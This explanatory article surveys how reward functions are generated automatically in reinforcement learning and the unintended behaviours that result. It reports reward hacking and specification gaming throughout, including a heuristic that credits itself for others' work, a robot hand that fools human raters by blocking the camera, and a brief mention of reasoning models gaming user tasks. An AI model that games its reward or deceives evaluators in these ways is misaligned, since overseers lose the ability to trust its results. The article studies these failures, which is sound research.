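# Unintended Behaviours from Automatically Generated Reward Functions

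## How reward functions are generated automatically, and what makes a behaviour unintended

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger numbers. The rule that supplies the numbers is the reward function. Traditionally a person writes it for each task, but it can also be generated automatically. A program can search through thousands of candidate rules and keep the best one. A formula can reward the program for encountering anything it has not seen before. A neural network can learn the rule from human comparisons, and a language model can write it as code or score the behaviour directly. Programs trained in these ways sometimes do things that nobody asked for or foresaw. These unintended behaviours range from better ways of doing the task to ways of collecting the reward without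 doing it.

### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a simulated room or a real room. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function R returns a number. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, and one recorded run of a policy is a rollout. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a home-cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

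Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on building rewards out of reusable modules, gives the expected return as

J(π; R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where t counts the steps, γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1, and E is the average over everything that happens by chance. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of what it would count now. To train an agent is to look for a policy that makes J as large as possible.

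This procedure does not depend on where R came from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) write in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory and the algorithms are "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", provided the rewards are bounded. A generated reward therefore fits into the same training code as a handwritten one, and the agent has no access to what the designer intended. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy optimises the reward that someone implemented, regardless of what that person intended. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *EUREKA* that the same reward can perform very differently when only the settings of the learning algorithm change, so *MLREF* goes too far in claiming that the choice of reward function entirely determines the behaviour.

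People automate reward design because they find it hard to do by hand. A survey cited in *EUREKA* found that 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners it polled design rewards by manual trial and error, and that 89% consider the results sub-optimal. Some behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to express in numbers. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) gives the examples of a humanoid robot doing a back flip and a racing program that should win while showing good sportsmanship.

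### Four ways to generate a reward

A reward generator is any process that produces a reward function in place of a person writing one for the task. Search is the oldest approach that treats reward generation as a problem in its own right. The researcher fixes a space of candidate rewards, trains an agent on each, scores the trained agents with a separate fitness measure F, and keeps the reward whose agent scored best. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate, 3,240 in one experiment. Later work replaced exhaustive search with evolution, which varies and selects reward programs, or with gradient methods, which adjust the reward's parameters by differentiating through the agent's learning update. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) applies reward search to agents built on language models. Search takes a lot of compute because a candidate can be judged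 only after an agent has trained on it.

A formula can compute the reward from the agent's experience so far, without any candidates to choose from. For instance, it might give higher rewards for states that are less like earlier ones. This is called intrinsic reward, by analogy with curiosity and play in animals. A person writes the formula, but not for the task at hand, and what it rewards depends on what the environment contains. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues doubt that any computational feature separates intrinsic rewards from ordinary ones. They see a continuum in how directly the rewarded behaviour relates to success. Formulas can also use the experience of other agents, as when a program that designs game levels receives the difference between two players' scores as its reward.

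A reward model comes from comparisons. The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time a person sees two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network then learns to assign numbers to behaviour so that the preferred clips come out higher. Under the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

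where r_A and r_B are the total rewards that the network gives the two clips. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the agent meanwhile trains on the network's output. The attraction, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain, is that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. Comparisons need not come from people, either: vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text, can supply them. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, see two drawbacks for robotics. Large reward models are costly to run inside thousands of parallel simulations, and they are hard to correct once a policy misbehaves.

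Language models can generate rewards in two ways. In the first, the model writes a program. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, writes this as code^g ~ LLM(g, info) and r^g(s) = code^g(s). Given a goal g and some information about the environment, the model returns code, which alone computes the reward for each state. The code is typically a weighted sum. For a robot that must lift a cube and hold it up, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, gives the example R = R_reach + R_lift + R_hold. In the second, the model judges the agent's behaviour, or a description of it, and its judgement serves as the reward. Code takes little compute to run, and a person can read it. A judgement can reflect things that no variable in the simulator records, but it leaves no rule to inspect, and Lee and colleagues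 warn that a score based on the similarity between a video and a text gives much the same number to quite different failures.

Many systems combine these approaches. The Gran Turismo system uses a language model to write reward code, trains an agent on each version, and uses a vision-language model to judge which agent drives best. The system uses these judgements to choose between rewards, and the agents never train on them directly.

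### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness its designer uses to judge the result, which reinforcement learning research had tended to treat as the same thing. Their framework consists of an agent, a space of possible reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest expected fitness. Later papers, including *EUREKA*, restate this as a tuple, (M, ℛ, π_M, F), and call it the reward design problem. *STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that writes rewards for humanoid robots, defines each part of the tuple.

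M is the world, itself made up of the possible states S, the possible actions A, and a transition function T for how each action changes the state. ℛ is the set of all candidate reward functions. π_M is the policy that comes out when a learning algorithm, 𝒜_M, trains an agent in M on one candidate R. F takes a finished policy and returns a single number for how well it does. F is available only through queries, meaning that the designer or the generator can run a policy and read off its score but cannot look inside F for instructions on how to raise it. The problem is then to find

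R* ∈ arg max over R in ℛ of E[ F(𝒜_M(R)) ]

An outer search looks for an R that produces a policy with a high F. For each R it tries, an inner search looks for a policy with a high return under R, without using F.

An agent can achieve more fitness when trained on a separate reward R than on F itself, because R can include things that F leaves out but that help the agent learn. Singh and colleagues showed this in a small experiment. Their agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and its fitness goes up by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of one in ten at each step. Each candidate reward gave a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best candidate gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and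 −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it included a small penalty on thirst that does not appear in F. Agents trained on it ended their lives of 75,000 steps with more fitness than agents trained on the best reward that depended only on hunger.

F does not have to be a formula. In *REvolve* (2024), where a language model evolves reward code for tasks such as driving, F comes from people who watch the trained policies and rate them. The Gran Turismo team assumes that the system cannot consult F during the search. The team notes that a fitness measure can be as hard to design as a reward, and that in some projects F exists only in the user's head and changes as the user sees what the agents do. Lee and colleagues replace F with a score for how well the behaviour matches a written instruction. This brings the measure closer to what the person said, though the person may have meant something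 else.

### Intent, fitness and reward

The tuple has no symbol for the intent, which is what the person who set the task wants. The intent includes everything the person would have insisted on if asked but never wrote down. F is a measurable proxy for the intent, and R is a further proxy, which the generator chose for its effect on F. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* makes a similar distinction for machine learning in general, between the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Automatic generation splits the proxy objective in two, because the person specifies F, or something that serves the same purpose, and a machine specifies R.

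The following example and its numbers are invented. A robot must bring a cup of water to a table. The person who set the task wants a drink but didn't think to say that the water should stay in the cup. F checks whether the cup is on the table and gives a small bonus for speed. The generator has produced a reward R. A second reward, R′, is included for comparison and differs from R only in how much it gives for hovering beside the table.

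| Behaviour | Intent | F | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the cup to the table | 1.0 | 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Flinging the cup onto the table | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hovering beside the table, cup in hand | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

An agent trained well on R will fling the cup, because flinging earns 9, the highest reward R gives for any behaviour. The generator then evaluates this behaviour with F and gets 0.95. A reward that taught carrying would have scored 0.9, so R is the better choice by F, the generator's only standard. The fault lies in F, which counts cups and ignores water. A more powerful generator would only arrive at the flinging sooner, so a person has to check for spilled water.

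R′ fails differently. Suppose it gives a small reward for every moment the cup is near the table and stops once the cup is down. The behaviour with the highest reward is then to hover and never let go, for a total of 12. This is neither what the person wants nor what F rewards, so the fault here is in R′ itself. Hovering scores 0 on F, so any search that checks F will discard R′. A generator that never checks an F has no such filter. Novelty formulas usually work that way, and so does a language model that writes its reward code once and stops.

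The agent's learning ability also matters. A weaker learner might never discover throwing and settle for carrying, which scores 7, and everyone would then be satisfied with both R and F. Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss.

Each of these gaps has turned up in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* demonstrates the gap between intent and F on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 policies trained to walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both scored about as well. Only two people rated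 the policies, and both co-wrote the paper, but the result for rocking in place doesn't depend on their judgement of which gaits look natural.

The grid world with food and water shows that reward (R) can diverge from fitness (F). Some of the 3,240 candidate reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far more of the time than the winning one did, but produced little fitness because they rewarded not being thirsty so heavily.

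Where a project has no separate F, R can diverge directly from the intent. Dharna and colleagues recount how a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp objects using comparisons made by people who saw the scene from a single camera angle. The agent learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The reward model, trained on what people believed they saw, rewarded this behaviour. The experimenters added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

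A fault can also lie in the environment, even when R and F are mostly sound. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from leaky environments because the two need different repairs, though the categories overlap. Designers repair a flawed reward by changing what the agent is rewarded for, and a leaky environment by fixing a bug or adding an explicit rule where there had only been an assumption. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment together define the task. One could argue, for example, that the sliding robot's reward should have accounted for how it used its legs.

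### Emergent, unintended, hacked

A behaviour is emergent when it arises from training without anyone programming it. Nearly everything a trained agent does is emergent in this sense, including what its designers hoped for. For example, a simulated robot's walk is emergent even when walking was the task. A behaviour is unintended when the people who set the task neither asked for it nor foresaw it. Writers often merge the two ideas, as Dharna and colleagues do when they speak of abilities "not explicitly programmed or anticipated". It helps to keep them separate because people may anticipate a behaviour that nobody programmed.

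A behaviour that nobody asked for or foresaw isn't necessarily bad. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, although players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have since adopted the idea. The move was unforeseen, but it was what the designers wanted from a program built to win.

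Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of unexpected solutions, with AlphaGo's Move 37 at one end and a robot arm's solution to a Lego stacking task at the other. The arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down without stacking it. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two sorts of solution apart. Both systems found an unexpected way to get a high score, and the arm's solution counts as a failure only because it wasn't what the designers intended.

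The term reward hacking adds that comparison. Informally, it means gaining reward in a way that defeats the intent. Flinging the cup is reward hacking, even though it satisfies F, and so is hovering beside the table, but Move 37 is not. Some wordings are looser. Dharna and colleagues describe an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward", which would also cover Move 37 if taken literally. Formal definitions exist too, but they do not all count the same behaviours as reward hacking.

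Most authors use "specification gaming" as a synonym for "reward hacking". Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as interchangeable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reserves "reward hacking" for models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training. It studies specification gaming in deployment, where a trained model exploits flaws in the task a user has given it. The paper allows that this behaviour may well originate in reward hacking, but the model no longer receives any reward for it once training is over.

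## Reward functions found by evolutionary search

Programs scored their own parts well before anyone treated reward design as a search problem. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford around 1980 to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics. A heuristic could propose tasks, suggest conjectures and write further heuristics. Each had a worth, a number up to about 1,000 that affected how much the program used it. Eurisko raised the worth of heuristics whose suggestions turned out well, so it had to record which heuristic had made each suggestion. In the log of a run by Lenat (1981), for example, the task of finding examples of perfect squares has a priority of 825, a stated reason, and a note crediting heuristic H7.

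H59 was one of the first heuristics that Lenat's program Eurisko generated. Its worth soon rose to 999, and Lenat could not at first work out what it was contributing. Whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received a share of the credit without contributing anything. Ordinary safeguards were little help because the heuristics could rewrite most of the program, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for the heuristics to change.

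Eurisko was not a reinforcement learner, and a person had written its rule for assigning worth, so H59 is only a forerunner of the later cases. It also went further than the robot that flings the cup, because the robot does move the cup, whereas H59 left the conjectures unchanged and altered the record used to compute the score. In the searches described below, the agents cannot access the code that computes R or F, and their unexpected behaviour comes from what the rewards encourage.

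### Thirst, boxes and a short life

The gridworld agents of Singh and colleagues, which did best with a small penalty on thirst, were very simple learners. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, b ranges over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acts at random.

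Given unlimited time, Q-learning would find the best policy from fitness alone. An agent that received 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would eventually learn that drinking makes eating possible. But it receives nothing for its first drink, or for the walk from the water to the food. The value of a meal has to spread back through the agent's value estimates step by step, and its life ends after 75,000 steps. A reward function that slightly penalises thirst encourages the agent to drink before it has learned the connection between drinking and eating. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that well-designed internal rewards can compensate for an agent's limitations.

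Negative rewards also encourage exploration. The agent's estimates of each action's value start close to zero, so a small penalty makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries something new. A reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else doesn't have this effect. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is why rewards of that form did very poorly.

Under the winning reward, a hungry agent received 0.04 less if it was also thirsty, and fitness peaked at this penalty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst in this way, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. The reward for having just eaten looks odd, since it was 1.0 for a thirsty agent and only 0.5 for one that was not thirsty. An agent is thirsty after a meal only if thirst has just returned, and the difference probably has no purpose, because a search keeps the whole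 set of numbers that scored best, including any that made little difference.

The trained agent walks back and forth between food and water and rarely leaves the corridor that joins them. Going to the water is not part of the fitness measure or any instruction.

A second experiment, which put two boxes in the same grid, produced stranger behaviour. When an agent opened a closed box, it had to eat the food on the next step, while the box was half open, or the food escaped. Each meal raised fitness by one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain fitness in that time. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 in most other situations. Its agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. Unlike agents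 with the best hunger-based reward, they had already learned to open boxes when the food appeared. They also ran between the two boxes and ate from both, which gained more fitness than staying at one.

Singh and colleagues describe the box-opening as play. They designed the experiment to see whether such behaviour would appear, so although it was emergent, it was hardly unintended. But someone who watched only the first 10,000 steps would have seen an agent increasing its reward without gaining fitness, and could reasonably have called it reward hacking. The reward was good only because food arrived later, and the search could account for this because it scored fitness over the agent's whole lifetime.

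### Rewards that evolve without a fitness formula

Singh and colleagues still had to write the fitness function F, but Ackley and Littman (1992) had earlier done without one in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Each creature in their simulated world inherited a neural network that evaluated its situation, and a second network learned to choose actions that led to situations the first rated highly. Creatures with helpful evaluations tended to survive and pass on their evaluation networks, with mutations. Nobody specified what a creature should seek or avoid, so its likes and dislikes had to evolve. Singh and colleagues credit the work as a predecessor but say it lacks a theoretical framework. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, later argued that an animal's means of judging its actions, such as pain, must evolve along with its behaviour.

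A more recent simulation of the same kind produced a reward that its designers did not expect. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates agents that must keep up their energy to live longer and have more children. Each child inherits its parent's reward function with mutations. Starting from random values, the populations evolved a positive reward for food, as one would expect. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases, which makes sense because moving uses energy. In others it became strongly positive, which can make agents too active and inefficient at foraging.

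Agents rewarded for moving did well enough to survive and reproduce, which was the only standard in that world. This kind of evolution removes rewards that do badly in competition with the others present, and an inefficient reward can last if the agents that have it still find enough to eat. A designer who wanted efficient foragers would have had to add efficiency as a requirement.

### Evolved programs and evolved robot rewards

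Exhaustive search becomes impractical once a reward depends on more than a few variables. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming instead, which evolves small programs by varying the ones that have scored well. This search was not limited to a fixed list of values, and on the hungry-thirsty task it found a reward that outperformed the best one from exhaustive search, though both rewards used the same two variables, hunger and thirst. Adding the agent's position improved the result slightly. Niekum then added up to four variables that were pure noise, which slowed evolution only a little, apparently because the evolved programs soon stopped using them.

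The novelty here was in the rewards. Niekum measured fitness and described no new behaviours in the agents. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) wrote in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that searching for a reward should be especially useful when environments vary, when they change during the agent's life, and when that life is short. William Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the gain in their experiments seemed slight in an unchanging environment and larger when the environment changed or agents had short lives. This fits the explanation based on agents' limitations, since a helpful reward matters most to an agent with little time to learn.

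Odd behaviour is easier to see in robots. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) searched for rewards for four simulated robot tasks, including one in which a humanoid has to get up off the floor. They kept the terms of each benchmark's usual reward, such as progress, control effort, impacts and a bonus for staying alive, and searched only for the weights. Their system trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, and used a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next weights to try. They call this method evolutionary, though it has little in common with breeding computer programs.

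Faust and colleagues ran each search with two versions of F: a single measurement, such as distance travelled or height reached, and the benchmark's standard reward. The two seemed about equally good by score, but the videos showed different behaviour. When F was height, the best humanoid rose to a crouch, a little above kneeling, and stayed there. When F was the standard reward, the humanoid stood up fully, which no other policy managed, and then fell down and stood up again in a loop. A person who wanted a robot to stand up would presumably accept neither. Faust and colleagues do not explain the loop, which they found only by watching the robot.

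The search found rewards that performed better than the hand-tuned ones. With one of the two learning algorithms, its gain on humanoid locomotion was 489% over a search that tuned the learning settings instead. Using the single measurement also saved work, because someone who can measure distance does not have to decide how much each impact should count.

### How people design rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people design rewards by trial and error, the work that a reward search would replace. Ma and colleagues cite its survey of 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward, 22 of whom (92%) used trial and error. The figure of 89% for sub-optimal rewards doesn't match the survey answers, since four of the 24 reported no suboptimal behaviour after training, which leaves at most 83% who did. Seven had seen an agent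 exploit a loophole in the reward and had changed the reward to close it.

In the experiment that followed, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning had about an hour to train an agent on a version of the hungry-thirsty task. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They chose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings, and saw a graph of true performance as each agent trained. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from F itself, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties. They tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions.

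Booth and colleagues then computed the policy that a nearly perfect learner would adopt under each submitted reward. For 53% of the participants, this policy did worse than the best policy for the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The resulting reward was 1.0 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1.0 for both. Under this reward, an agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever.

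At the water, the agent receives 0.3 for every step on which it is hungry but not thirsty. If it sets out for food nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid that most participants used, it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before thirst returns. Once thirsty, it loses 1.0 per step until it gets back to the water. The participant had ranked the states sensibly enough, but rewards accumulate, so a modest reward that the agent can collect indefinitely may be worth more than a large one that requires a risky journey. Of the 30 participants, 83% ranked states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

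A search that checks F would discard this reward because an agent that only drinks has a fitness of zero. It would also discard the reward that led to hovering.

### Overfitting a reward to its learner

The other fault that Booth and colleagues found is one that searches share. They call a combination of learning algorithm, settings and environment a learning context. A reward R₁ is overfit to a context D₁, or to a small set of them, if there is another reward R₂ such that

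E[F | R₁, D₁] > E[F | R₂, D₁], but E[F | R₁, D] < E[F | R₂, D]

where D is the wider range of contexts in which someone might use the reward. In other words, R₁ wins where the designer tested it and loses in general.

Booth and colleagues counted 15 of 22 participants (68%) as overfitting their rewards. One of the 15 tried a reward that gave a standard algorithm about 138,000 steps without hunger over its whole training, then submitted another that gave it about 1,000. To get the count, the researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward, instead of using the algorithms participants had chosen. A participant counted as overfitting if any discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with any of the three. The count is generous because it also includes participants who simply picked a worse reward.

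Their evidence on automatic search is more direct, because one of their experiments amounts to such a search. They assigned one of nine reward values to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, excluded the reward functions that were obviously wrong, and trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196. When they repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate, the rankings of the reward functions barely agreed, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function produced about 13,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8, averaged over 1,000 new runs.

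Some of this disagreement is probably luck. The rankings used only ten agents per reward, and among 5,196 candidates a few will do well by chance. The reward that ranked first at a discount factor of 0.99 gave −0.05 for hunger and 0.5 for its absence, whatever the agent's thirst. When Booth and colleagues retested it at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, it did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first there. So a top-ranked reward can also do well in other settings, and a search is more likely to find one that does if it retests its leading candidates. However, the same reward did clearly worse than another when the learning rate changed.

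Singh and colleagues found that every reward that outperformed the hunger-only ones also penalized thirst. Their agents had a single long life, and they judged each reward at the learning rate and amount of random exploration that suited it best. Booth and colleagues restarted their agents every 200 steps, and the best-performing reward ignored thirst. The benefit of the thirst penalty therefore seems to depend more on the kind of learner and how long it runs without a restart than on what the task requires.

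Results from Faust's robots also suggest that reward functions can overfit to the learning algorithm used in the search, though less conclusively. For a two-legged walker judged by distance, the search weighted control effort about twice as heavily as speed with one algorithm, but only about a fifteenth as heavily with the other. Establishing overfitting would require training each algorithm on the other's reward, which Faust and colleagues did not report doing. Some weights may also matter so little that a search could give them almost any value.

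Automatic search can overfit as people do, and it has more opportunity to, because it compares thousands of rewards where a participant compared four. The overfitting arises because the reward design problem scores a reward by F(𝒜_M(R)), the fitness of what one particular algorithm learns from it. A search could instead average F over several algorithms and settings, much as Singh and colleagues averaged over several placements of food and water, but it would have to train proportionally more agents for every candidate. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the other design choices together, since existing systems usually fix the reward first and then tune everything else around it. They also advise practitioners to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm, so that changing the algorithm requires a new search but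 does not change the problem statement.

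## Rewards computed from novelty and from other agents' scores

People use novelty formulas when the task's own reward is too rare to learn from. In a long game, for example, an agent may press buttons tens of thousands of times before it wins anything. People hope that an agent looking for new things will come across the task along the way. These formulas usually run without a fitness measure to filter out bad rewards.

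### Two ways to measure novelty

One common formula rewards surprise. While the agent acts, a second neural network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the reward is the size of the network's mistake. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compute it as

rₜ = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

where xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, φ is an encoding that turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, and f is the network's prediction of the next encoding. The network trains on everything the agent sees, so its error shrinks in familiar places and the agent has to move on to earn more.

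The other formula rewards distance from memory. The program stores past observations m₁, m₂ and so on, and compares each new observation x with the nearest of them:

r(x) = 1 if minᵢ d(x, mᵢ) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here d measures distance and τ is a threshold. Each rewarded observation is added to the memory, so it cannot be rewarded again.

An invented example shows how the two formulas differ. An agent observes only the brightness of its surroundings. A door always leads to a room of brightness 8, and a lamp beside the door flickers at random between 0 and 4. The prediction network first guesses 0 for the room and halves its error with each visit, so the rewards, which are the squared errors, are 64, 16, 4 and 1. The best possible guess for the lamp is 2, which is always wrong by 2, so the lamp gives a reward of 4 every time. From the fourth visit on, the lamp gives more reward than the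 room. With a memory and a threshold of 1, the agent gets one reward for the room and two for the lamp, one for each setting, and nothing after that. The memory formula would keep rewarding the agent for long only if the lamp had a great many settings.

Novelty can still be a good guide to a task. Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and withheld both the score and the signal that a game had ended. With one of the encodings, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing brings back the full wall, which the network already predicts well, so the agent learns to avoid losing. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty works as a reward in these games because designers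 make games that lead players from one new thing to the next.

However, novelty matches score only loosely. In a few games the curious agents did worse than random play. In Pong their rallies kept getting longer while their scores levelled off, because they were keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win points. When Burda and colleagues had curious agents control both paddles, the rallies ran longer than the game emulator could handle, and it began to cycle through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents.

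### Watching the flowers

The programmer Peter Whidden used the memory formula to train an agent on *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks from town to town, catches and trains creatures, and fights the leaders of local gyms. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Whidden explains that the program compared each new screen with an index of shrunken screenshots. If it found no match within the threshold, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the index.

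This seemed to work at first. The agent soon left the room where the game begins and went outdoors, but then it stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden studied the area and found that the agent stayed because the animated water, flowers and people walking around kept producing screens that were not in the index.

Several things in the town moved at once. A single short animation would have run out of new pictures, like the lamp with two settings. But if the water has four frames, the flowers have two, and each of two walkers can stand on any of 20 squares, these invented numbers give 4 × 2 × 20 × 20 = 3,200 different screens without the player taking a step. Any screen that differed enough from the stored ones earned as much reward as the first sight of a new street, and waiting for one was easier than walking to the next town.

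Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold. Animated water and flowers change a small part of the screen, whereas a new place changes most of it, so a threshold between the two rewards travel but not the animation. The repeated rewards stopped, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This fix would not work for an animation that fills the screen, and a high threshold also leaves small changes unrewarded even when they matter.

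Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap needed the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that sees raw pixels. An agent that received only the information "there are flowers here" would not have been caught. They add that such an agent might look for novelty in its descriptions instead, which would move the problem to a higher level without removing it. A language model has already supplied an intrinsic reward at that level for an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack.

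Even without the flowers, the novelty reward drew the agent away from the rest of the game. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, an article about Whidden's video on the project, the agent ran away from every battle because only new sights earned reward. Whidden added a handwritten reward for the total level of the agent's creatures. The agent then bought a notoriously weak creature called Magikarp more than 10,000 times, since each purchase added five levels. It also never found its way through Mt. Moon, a cave on the way to the second gym. GamesRadar attributes this to passages that all look alike, which is a guess, but a reasonable one because the novelty reward depends on how different the screen looks.

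In October 2024 Whidden replaced the screenshot index with a reward for reaching new map coordinates. An agent can't earn this reward by standing still while the screen changes. Whidden's project page, *PokemonRedExperiments*, lists the replacement among several changes in a version that reaches Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave.

Whidden also worked on a later study that measured the effects of such a reward, *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025). The agent received 0.005 for each new coordinate in a run and 2 for each event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, so one event was worth 400 new coordinates. Without the coordinate reward, the agent hardly got beyond its home town. It rarely beat the first gym leader when that reward was multiplied by ten.

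The length of a run also affected the agent's behaviour. Pleines and colleagues normally gave the agent 10,240 steps and added 2,048 for each event it completed, so winning a battle also gave it more time to explore. When they fixed the length at 81,920 steps, the agent did reach Cerulean City, but it avoided battles and menus because they used up steps that it could use for walking. It neglected these parts of the game, which involve standing still, because the reward encouraged efficient exploration, not because anything on the screen distracted it.

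### The noisy television

Curiosity researchers call the flower-watcher's problem the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for surprise should keep watching a television that shows random pictures. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and the reward for surprise to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they built a test for it. Their agent had to cross a simulated maze of nine rooms to reach a goal in the room furthest from its start. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Agents with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error typically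 learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both of the encodings they tried. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, but only after much longer training. The television therefore did not prevent learning entirely, at least for agents that were also rewarded for reaching the goal. The researchers published learning curves but gave no figure for the delay.

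The television keeps attracting the agent because the network can learn what the channels look like but not which one comes next, so training removes only part of its error. Burda and colleagues note that even a perfect model would leave the agent with a reward equal to the entropy of the change, a measure of how random it is. The same lasting error arises without true randomness when the network is too weak to learn a regular pattern or the agent sees too little of its surroundings. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a theoretical paper on added rewards, calls watching the television a reward-hacking policy.

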